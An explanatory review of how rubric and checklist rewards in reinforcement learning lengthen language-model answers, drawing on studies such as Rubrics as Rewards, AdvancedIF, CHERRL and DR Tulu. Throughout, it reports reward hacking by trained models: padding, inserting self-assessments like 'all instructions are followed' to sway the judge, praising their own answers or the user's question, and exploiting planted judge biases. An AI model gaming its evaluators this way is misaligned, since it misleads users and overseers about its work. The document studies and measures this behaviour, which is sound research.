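# Growing answer length in reinforcement learning with rubric rewards, 2024–2026

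## How rubric rewards work and why longer answers can earn more

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards trains language models on tasks with no single correct answer, such as medical advice, essays or research summaries. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about chest pain, it might include naming the warning signs of a heart attack, telling the person to call an ambulance, and not recommending a wrong dose of aspirin. A checklist is a rubric of yes/no questions. A language model called the judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the resulting score becomes the reward. The model in training is called the policy.

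The method spread quickly after 2024. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that developers of widely used models now build rubric-like criteria into their training, though the developers document these practices only in part. The survey also lists "verbosity exploitation" among the ways a policy can game a rubric, meaning that optimizing for completeness leads it to produce long answers with little in them. Shan and Shao present this as their own synthesis of earlier work, not as an established finding. Their caution is reasonable, because an answer that grows during training may have gained facts the reader needed or only padding, which is text that earns reward without making the answer more useful, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

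Training repeats a loop in which the policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge grades each answer, and the training algorithm makes text like the better answers more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used in many rubric studies, compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt's group of answers. In its original form, it also divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, so an answer's reward matters only relative to the others in its group.

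Many training runs add a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the untrained model (the same model before rubric training, which has already had ordinary training). In the notation of Shan and Shao, the policy $\pi_\theta$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the untrained model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The penalty limits drift in general. It does not single out length.

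### Adding up the criteria

The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward is additive aggregation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The judge scores each criterion separately. The result is the answer's rubric coverage, the share of the rubric's weight that it earns.

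Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and an answer meets four, for a reward of 0.40. Adding three sentences that each meet one more criterion raises the reward to 0.70, and the formula does not penalize the added length. If the rubric gains an eleventh criterion of the same weight, "the answer is concise", which only the short answer passes, the short answer gets 5/11, or about 0.45, and the long one still gets more, at 7/11, or about 0.64. To reverse the order, the concision criterion would need more weight than the three criteria that only the long answer meets put together. GRPO can weaken the fix further because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. The new criterion shrinks the gap between the two answers from 0.30 to 0.18, but in a group that contains only these two kinds of answer, the division cancels that reduction and the long answers are reinforced as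 strongly as before.

One of the three sentences may still be the warning the patient most needed. But if they are beside the point, they cause answer dilution, in which the part that answers the question makes up less of the response or comes later in it.

How strongly a rubric favours longer answers depends on what its criteria reward. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as an error or a forbidden element. Extra text can earn presence-based points but lose absence-based ones, so a rubric with mostly presence-based criteria favours the longer answer unless the addition introduces mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that, in medical answers, an edit that merely named a rubric item without properly explaining it raised the additive reward, even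 before any training.

The alternative is whole-rubric scoring, in which the judge reads all the criteria at once and returns a single score. Gunjal and colleagues had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10, then rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1. With this method, meeting another criterion doesn't automatically raise the reward, and a judge could in principle mark down a bloated answer. But the judge has little reason to do so, because its instructions define the rating by how well the answer satisfies the criteria and do not mention length.

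Whole-rubric scoring also leaves more room for the judge's biases to affect the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise, and includes a preference for verbosity among the biases. Training can therefore raise the score by increasing only the bias term. This can also happen with additive scoring, since a judge may be lenient about whether a long answer has met a criterion, but the leniency applies to each criterion separately.

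### Length bias before rubric rewards

Growing answer length was already a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which predates rubric rewards. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models come to give longer answers higher scores because raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and long answers look thorough. The survey also summarises work by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew over successive rounds of training, with more repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Optimising for length accounted for a large part of the gains measured in that work.

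Automatic benchmarks had the same weakness. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the same model for concise answers and then for as much detail as possible. Its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted chance of a win is

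$$\mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\mathrm{len}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta\mathrm{len})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models, the middle term the difference in length between their answers, and the last term the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After this correction, the same switch from concise to detailed raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison used 38 models and had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, so the correction probably improved the match with human votes, but this is much less certain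 than the drop in sensitivity to length.

Researchers also began measuring length in training on written criteria in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described an early system in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, in which they trained OpenAI models on rules about refusing unsafe requests. Their main results include rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals, along with scores on capability tests, but not answer length. The rules probably would not have lengthened answers much, because the ideal firm refusal under them is a brief apology and a statement of inability to help.

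The first figures come from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024). Llama 2 70B graded its own answers on an additive five-point scale and was then trained on pairs of its best and worst answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its average answer length on the AlpacaEval prompts rose from 1,092 characters before this training to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. The method is closely related to rubric training but differs in using one fixed set of criteria for every prompt. Length more than doubled even though the fifth point required an answer "without extraneous information".

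The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but this version of the benchmark does not correct for length, and Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed. A blind human comparison also favoured the later models, but it covered 50 instructions, the raters were the paper's own authors, and the answers were not matched for length. The model may well have improved, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement was due to length.

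A July 2024 follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, used the same five-point scale with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It describes a "length explosion" under the original recipe and attributes it to the judge's bias. To control length, it picked the shortest answer among those scoring near the top as the winner and the longest among those near the bottom as the loser. In the fourth round of a self-rewarding run, answers were 2,063 characters long without this control and had a raw win rate of 36.1%. With a strong setting, they were 1,806 characters long and had a raw win rate of 32.0%. AlpacaEval's length correction reversed the order, giving win rates of 34.7% without the control and 35.8% with it. The corrected difference is small, but it gives no sign that the longer answers were better.

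### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues proposed rubric rewards for medicine and science in July 2025 and cited length bias as one reason. They wrote that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit superficial features of answers, with response length as their first example. They intended explicit criteria for each prompt to tie the reward to substance.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, in separate runs for medicine and science with about 20,000 prompts each. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini served as the training judge, whose verdicts set the reward. Stronger OpenAI models had written the rubrics from reference answers, averaging seven or eight items per prompt. The main comparison was a run in which the same judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric.

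Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria. These cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following. A judge model marks each answer against the criteria for its conversation. The best rubric-trained model, which used whole-rubric scoring, beat the rubric-free run by up to 31% in relative terms. When they announced the work, Gunjal and colleagues had reported a gain of 28% on a subset of 1,000 conversations.

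However, HealthBench is itself a rubric test, so a policy that has learned to cover more items will score higher on it whether or not the added items help anyone. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, are somewhat reassuring because the rubric-trained model gained up to 7% there, and a longer answer does not make a wrong choice right. But those results come from a different subject and a different training run, so they do not settle whether the medical answers improved.

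The paper and its appendices don't report answer lengths, so readers can't tell whether the medical answers grew. The paper gives average word counts only for the questions, 45 words in medicine and about 53 in science.

The appendices do give a good view of the incentives. One sample question gives a patient's weight and blood values and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to administer in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 mEq (milliequivalents). The rubric has seven items, and their weights add up to 5.3 under the paper's additive scoring (1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls). A reply that states only the right dose meets one essential item and earns 1.0/5.3, or 0.19. Most of the remaining credit is for material a clinician might well want, such as the formula and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit.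 Another 0.13 is for working the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation, even though the question already gives them.

Across the whole medical dataset, pitfall items make up 13% of the criteria and, under the same weights, about 16% of the total weight. The other categories mostly reward stating, identifying or explaining something. Pitfall items can also reward longer answers, because the instructions for writing rubrics had many of them begin with "Does not mention", and an answer avoids such a pitfall by adding a sentence. In the bicarbonate example, the pitfall is failing to mention the risk of correcting too fast. Removing all the pitfall items from training left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, while training on the essential items alone lowered it to 34.9%.

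The instructions suggest an optional rubric item for concision "if brevity is valued", with a weight of 0.3, less than half that of a single important fact. One variant replaced the tailored rubrics with the same four general criteria for every prompt, weighted equally. One criterion required the answer to be concise, so brevity carried a quarter of the reward. This variant did worse on HealthBench than the tailored rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues plausibly attribute the result to the generic wording, which misses what each prompt needs. But shorter answers would also have lost points on a test that counts items covered, and without answer lengths there is no way to distinguish the two explanations.

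### Four tests of added text

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) still described how well rubric scores resist gaming as underexplored. Researchers have four main tests of whether longer answers are better, and each misses something.

A length-matched comparison brings answers or training runs to similar length, so that length alone cannot explain a difference in score. Researchers can limit answer length during training or compare only answers of similar length afterwards. Statistical adjustment is a simpler substitute. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored models under different verbosity conditions, found that scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale with a maximum of 1, and used that slope to correct each answer's score. The HealthBench Professional benchmark has a similar correction,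 which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies around a reference length of 2,000 characters. If the rubric-trained model still scores higher at equal length, it has learned something besides writing more. If the advantage disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because a model needs room to add a necessary warning and matching removes that room. Adjustment also assumes that all extra text has the same effect on the score, but a slope estimated from models told to be wordy may not fit the text that models write after rubric training.

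In rubric-free judging, a judge sees two answers without a rubric and picks the better one. This removes the credit for covering listed items and comes closer to what a reader would want to know. The judge's bias toward longer answers remains, however, as the swing on AlpacaEval showed. A verdict for the shorter answer from before training is strong evidence of harm because it goes against that bias, while a verdict for the longer answer may be due to the bias. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different model families disagreed about whether training had made science answers better or worse.

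To count claims, a researcher, or more often a model, splits each answer into separate statements and checks whether each one is true. This can show whether a longer answer added only facts or also added errors. The comparison needs both totals and rates, because an answer twice as long with the same error rate contains twice as many mistakes. Claim counts don't measure relevance. Three accurate sentences on the history of aspirin would raise the number of true claims in a reply to someone with chest pain, even though they are padding.

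Human comparison is the closest test to asking readers which answer they prefer, but it is slow and expensive, so samples are often small. People also have some of the bias toward longer answers that the other tests try to remove. Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncontrolled because the human raters in their data favoured longer answers too. Human votes therefore deserve the most weight when the raters know the subject, do not know which model wrote which answer, and see answers of about the same length.

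## Checklist and rubric training for instruction following

A request for a friendly 200-word product description that doesn't mention the price is easy to break into yes/no questions. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a training method on such questions in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

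A model that writes a checklist from the instruction alone may simply repeat the instruction in pieces. The researchers therefore had four smaller models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, produce answers of varying quality to each instruction. The large model read these answers and listed the ways they could fail, and each became a checklist item with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The extra step seems to have helped. On FollowBench, a test of prompts with several constraints, the trained model met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% after training on checklists written from the instruction alone.

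For training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72B model, as training judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the researchers took the mean for each item. Where code could check an item exactly, such as the number of commas, they averaged the program's verdict with the judge's score. The answer with the higher weighted average over all items counted as the better one. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the 7B model on them with DPO, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

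### The universal requirement

In early experiments, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking. It probably happened because a response can satisfy a checklist item such as "Does the text cover multiple ways?" by merely mentioning several ways.

To fix this, they added a "universal requirement" to every checklist. The response must address the request directly, without "excessive or off-topic information", and its tone must suit the context. This requirement has the maximum weight of 100, whereas the rubric-writing instructions of Gunjal and colleagues made concision an optional item with a low weight.

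One sample prompt is about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Its checklist has five items, weighted 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75, and the last two already require leaving out irrelevant information and being concise. With the universal requirement added, items that discourage surplus text make up 250 of 520 points, or 48%. A sample translation prompt has only two other items, each weighted 100, so the universal requirement makes up a third of the total.

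The universal requirement is weaker than its weight suggests because it combines two questions in one score, so an answer with some padding and a perfect tone could still do well on it. The ablations in the paper's main text vary how the checklists are written, how many scores the judge gives and whether programs help with scoring. None removes the universal requirement, so its effect on padding remains unknown.

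### What length control did to the gains

The researchers compared checklist training with DPO that used verdicts from two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or from the same 72B judge without checklists. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, with and without its length correction, and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a judge compares answers. Arena-Hard has a style correction that covers length and formatting. The table gives win rates in percent.

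| Source of the training signal | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Checklists | 36.2 | 37.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 37.6 | 38.1 | 50.8 | 46.4 |
| Judge with four general criteria | 33.7 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
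| Judge with one overall score | 28.8 | 33.4 | 51.0 | 44.4 |

On AlpacaEval, checklist training raised the raw win rate by 2.7 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 0.9, which suggests that answers grew somewhat. The 0.9-point gain is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.7 points for a win rate near 37% on 805 instructions, although a comparison on the same instructions is a little more precise.

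Training with the Skywork reward model shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.3 after length correction, and the raw score exceeds the corrected one, as one would expect if the answers had become longer than the baseline's. The corrected gain is still about six times that of the checklist model, so length explains only part of the reward model's lead.

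On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the gain from checklists grows from 3.3 points to 5.6 after the style correction, so longer or more heavily formatted answers do not explain the improvement. The paper's main text gives no answer lengths that could settle the question.

The evidence for checklists comes more from tests of explicit constraints. On FollowBench, checklist training raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while Skywork training lowered it to 69.5%. IFEval uses programs to check constraints such as word counts, so padding doesn't raise the score and may break a limit. Checklist training raised the share of prompts with every constraint met from 75.0% to 77.3% under IFEval's loose scoring, but only from 72.5% to 72.6% under strict scoring. Loose scoring allows an unneeded opening or closing line and some formatting. The larger gain under loose scoring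 may mean that the trained model added such lines to more of its correct answers, though the researchers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

### Self-evaluation written for the judge

DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model little chance to try new phrasing. When the policy writes new answers throughout training, any phrase that sways the judge can become more common. He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this happen at Meta in *AdvancedIF*, where they trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts written by people, with rubrics from a model trained on expert examples. In early experiments, the policy inserted remarks such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers. These remarks were padding, since they told the user nothing and served only to mislead the judge.

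The reward in this system was 1 if the judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise. This removes one incentive for padding, because covering one more item doesn't increase the reward while another item still fails. But it strengthens the incentive to persuade the judge, because a sentence that leads the judge to pass the last failed item raises the reward from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires a clean response without odd artifacts "such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second requires a complete last sentence, which suggests that some answers were running into the length limit. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion receives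 nothing, a much harsher penalty than for failing the universal requirement within a weighted average.

Two pairs of sample answers show the padding. In one pair, the task was to write an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote a single invitation. The policy trained with the ordinary judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points, rewrote the text three times and then started a fifth version.

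The other prompt asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the two extra criteria gives five jokes and a short introduction. The model trained without them adds a lot of text that would not help a teacher. Each joke is followed by a note listing the requirements it meets, and the set ends with a paragraph of assurances about all the jokes. The model then revises the second joke and prints the set again. A third copy, labelled as the final response, repeats the revised set with the notes, and a fourth copy begins after it.

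The paper states that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but its only evidence is these examples and a qualitative comparison. When the researchers removed the criteria, they again saw artifacts and "overlong responses". They don't report answer lengths or how often self-evaluation occurred with or without the criteria, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown. The criteria also depend on the same judge that the self-evaluation is meant to mislead.

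On the AdvancedIF benchmark, which counts only answers that satisfy their whole rubric, the average score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with o3-mini as the judge. On IFEval, which is checked by a program, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, but there was little room left for improvement.

### Partial credit and a case of shorter answers

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which is additive aggregation with equal weights. This averaged 53.6%, against 58.1% for the all-or-nothing reward. A half-and-half mixture of the two averaged 55.7% according to the paper, but the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8%, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. The all-or-nothing reward also had the advantage of matching how the benchmark counts success. The comparison doesn't show whether partial credit produced more padding, because it includes no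 lengths.

Partial credit can work well for training instruction following. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, rewarded the share of checklist items met and raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. According to their analysis, averaging many verdicts cancels some of the judge's errors, provided the errors are not strongly correlated, but it also rewards answers that leave a requirement unmet.

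They found a more extreme failure when the policy served as its own judge. Without safeguards, the model came to approve nearly everything. Its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Training can raise such a policy's reward by making its judging more lenient, even if its answers contain no persuasive remarks.

*Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric scoring, measured length directly and found that answers became shorter. The experiment used the 402 single-turn prompts in AdvancedIF, which have an average of 7.4 expert criteria each, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the 81 prompts held out for validation, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the mean length fell by 33%, from 1,097 tokens (words or parts of words) to 733. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30.

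Answers probably became shorter because AdvancedIF prompts often limit length or forbid certain details, and a long answer has more chances to break such rules. A medical rubric that lists facts to mention favors longer answers. The gain in score is less certain than the fall in length, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint on the same 81 prompts, and the p-value was already 0.032 before any correction for that choice. They also did not check whether the missing third of the text was padding. Still, the result shows that rewards based on separate criteria do not always lengthen answers.

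### A filter that cancels the reward

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found similar filler in a model meant mainly for creative writing and empathetic conversation. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early training stages that focused on a few abilities, rewards jumped suddenly without real improvement. The researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted them into recurring patterns and wrote a filter for all later stages.

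The filter gives a score of zero to any answer that contains praise of the user's question in the opening sentence or praise of the answer itself anywhere in the text, no matter how many other criteria the answer meets. Examples are "This is a great question" and a closing note that the response is well organised and accurate.

Huang and colleagues report that the filter stopped the reward spikes and let them train for longer. They don't publish a run without the filter or a count of how often the two habits occurred. Their reward also used saturation functions, which give less and less reward for further improvement on one criterion once it passes a threshold. This should reduce the incentive to keep elaborating on one point, but neither the filter nor the saturation functions penalize length, and a very long answer without praise still passes the filter.

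The paper reports no average answer lengths. Its claim of high "token efficiency" refers to the small training set of about 5,000 examples. The sample outputs suggest that training made answers longer. When asked to describe a character packing one suitcase to leave home forever, the trained model wrote more than twice as many words as the untrained one. However, these are selected examples, and readers may want the added description in a story, so they are weak evidence of padding.

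The average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but the IFEval score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. When the researchers trained only on creativity and empathy, IFEval dropped by 5.9 points. They attribute this to a conflict between those tasks and instruction following. They do not report answer lengths, so it is unclear whether wordier answers contributed.

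### Adding a known bias to the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces an environment called CHERRL that plants a known weakness in the judge, so that researchers can see when a rising score comes from that weakness and not from better answers. One judge scores the answer against the rubric in the normal way. Another looks only for a chosen habit and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy trains on the combined reward

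$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha \cdot b,$$

where $J_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the ordinary score, $b$ is the verdict on the habit, and $\alpha$, the size of the bonus, was 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the researchers record both parts, they can see when the combined reward keeps rising while the clean score stalls or falls. The clean score is still a language model's verdict, however, so it may contain biases of its own.

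The four planted biases favoured particular words, a particular format, a warm tone and explicit self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO separately on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, with one bias per run. Six of the eight runs led to hacking during training. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench.

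The researchers dated the start of a habit to the earliest step at which two measures both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the combined and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the habit. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. By this measure, self-praise on VerInstruct began at step 478, and the results ranged only from 478 to 492.

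Before rubric training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 33.3. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7, and training with either the word or the format bias lowered it to 27.3.

The harm did not show up when a judge compared answers without a rubric. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored 10.5, the untrained model 10.3, and the run without a planted bias 8.5. The researchers suspect that the self-praising model's habits happened to suit that judge's preferences. A good score from a judge without a rubric is therefore weak evidence that added text is useful, at least when that text praises the answer itself.

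### Why some habits appear early

The start of hacking varied from step 68 to step 478, and CHERRL offers an explanation based on how often each habit accompanied good work at the beginning. For the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, the researchers computed an odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{f/(1-f)}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of successful answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) that show the habit, and $f$ is the share of unsuccessful answers that do. A ratio above 1 means the habit is more common among successful answers. If 10% of unsuccessful answers praised themselves, a ratio of 0.53 would mean about 5.6% of successful ones did.

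| Dataset | Habit | Odds ratio | First step of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, habits with a lower ratio start later. The proposed explanation is that when a habit often occurs in answers with a high clean score, training reinforces it along with the good work, and it soon becomes common enough for the bonus to matter. Habits that occur mostly in failed answers do not get this reinforcement. The pattern held when the researchers changed $\alpha$ to 0.3 and 1.0, but it rests on six runs with one small model. The order is not perfect when the two datasets are combined, because the habit with the highest ratio was only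 the third to appear.

A habit that appears late in training can still be harmful. Qwen3-4B praised its own answer in 95% of trials when told to, so it could readily produce self-praise once training began to favour it. It produced the required format in only 66% of trials, and that habit spread more slowly after it appeared.

Length was not among the four biases tested, and CHERRL does not report how long the answers became. Some of the automated detectors that searched the training logs for hacking labeled their findings "length inflation", including one that examined the HealthBench run with self-praise. That detector placed the start at step 158, about 300 steps before the self-praise began. It may have detected real growth with another cause, or it may have been wrong.

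If the odds-ratio pattern also holds for length, how soon a policy learns to exploit a judge's bias toward long answers should depend heavily on the type of rubric. When most criteria are presence-based, longer answers will often be more successful from the start, so the policy should find the bias early. Exploiting it should take longer when prompts set word limits, because long answers then fail more often.

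## Deep research reports and research plans

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a long answer with sources. People who ask for a survey of a field usually want breadth, so a long answer is less suspicious than it would be for a question about a drug dose. It is also harder to judge, because a reader may have to check dozens of claims to tell whether the report is thorough or just long.

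In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe an open agent of this kind, first released in November 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, mostly written by GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. In the comparisons below, "the untrained model" means the fine-tuned model before training with rubric rewards.

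### How DR Tulu's rubrics change during training

Before training starts, a program searches the web or a database of papers for each question and collects the top ten results. A language model then writes a rubric from the question and these documents. The rubric must list at least five essential elements, each combining several specific requirements. These criteria stay in place throughout training. The researchers kept the original rubrics for about 4,000 questions taken from the *Rubrics as Rewards* data.

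Each training step then adds and removes other criteria:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question and runs its own searches for each.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, their search results and the existing criteria, and proposes a few new ones. Positive criteria describe strengths or relevant facts that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.
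3. GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, scores every answer on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The program measures how much the eight scores vary on each added criterion. It deletes any criterion on which all the answers scored the same and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the largest standard deviation.

The reward uses additive aggregation, but the judge can give half credit for a criterion, and faults can have negative weights.

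Deleting a criterion that every answer meets doesn't change the current update, since GRPO only compares answers with each other. But later answers no longer get any reward for including that material, which should slightly reduce the pressure to keep adding material.

Ranking the remaining criteria by standard deviation could have the opposite effect, because standard deviation measures how much a criterion separates the answers, not whether they differ in usefulness or only in length. With pass-or-fail scores, a criterion that four of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that a single answer meets has 0.33. If the four passing answers are also the four longest, the first criterion ranks near the top and continues to reward length.

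Searching before writing the criteria makes them more specific. Shao and colleagues call a criterion assertive if it states what the answer should contain, as in "should mention benchmarks A and B", and descriptive if it only names a topic, as in "should discuss benchmarks". Of the criteria that a model wrote from memory, 22% were assertive, compared with 56% of those based on an initial search and 52% of those added during training. A passing mention is less likely to satisfy an assertive criterion, but most assertive criteria still check only whether the answer includes something.

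Negative criteria can remove irrelevant text. In a small experiment, researchers trained the model repeatedly on one request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of retrieved documents). The only starting criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the method. Some answers contained unrequested Python code. When GPT-4.1 could add criteria, it wrote some that penalised code, and fewer answers contained code than in a run with the fixed criterion. However, a paragraph that is only slightly off topic is harder to spot than code in a survey paper. The instructions for writing new criteria also don't mention length, so a criterion against wordiness appears only if GPT-4.1 happens to treat wordiness as a fault.

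### Length, relevance and citations

DR Tulu's output first became shorter during training, then slowly grew, and began to shrink again after thousands of steps. These lengths include the text that the search tools returned, so they are a poor measure of answer length. They also dipped whenever the team ran out of search credits. Shao and colleagues suggest that the final decline came from the policy learning to stay within its limits on tool calls and output length (16,384 tokens).

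The paper gives the average length of finished answers only after training. It was 1,889 (the table does not state the unit) on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. Without a figure for the untrained model, readers cannot tell whether rubric training made the answers longer. Other results in the table show that high rubric coverage on this benchmark doesn't require great length. DR Tulu scored 92.4 for coverage, while OpenAI's Deep Research scored 91.5 with an average length of 6,445.

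Other measurements from before and after rubric training are more informative. The first four rows of the table come from ScholarQA-CS2 and the last four from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 open-ended research questions. Language models judged the answers on both.

| Measure | Untrained model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric coverage | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Answer precision (relevance) | 91.0 | 98.8 |
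| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| Depth | 35.3 | 44.5 |
| Instruction following | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Readability | 39.5 | 42.4 |

The rise in answer precision is the best evidence against padding, since off-topic material should have lowered that score. Readability also improved, though by the smallest amount. Neither score rules out text that is on topic but unnecessary, such as a repeated point.

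Of the four tests, the study comes closest to meeting the one that counts claims, because its citation scores depend on whether sources support individual statements. A supported claim can still be false if its source is wrong. The scores are also rates, so they don't show how the total number of poorly supported claims changed. DR Tulu averaged 35.8 citations per answer after training, but there is no figure for the untrained model to compare this with. The paper reports no comparison by human readers and none between answers matched for length.

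Part of the improvement in citations probably came from a separate citation reward, which padding can also increase. A judge splits the answer into claims and scores each from 0 to 1, and the average makes up 60% of this reward. A claim scores 0 if it needs a source but has none, and 1 if it needs no source. Suppose an answer has ten claims, six fully supported and four missing a source they need, for an average of 0.60. Adding five unsourced factual claims lowers the average to 0.40, but adding five remarks too obvious to need a source raises it to 0.73. The paper reports no evidence that the policy padded its answers this way, and the rubric reward may have limited the benefit of doing so.

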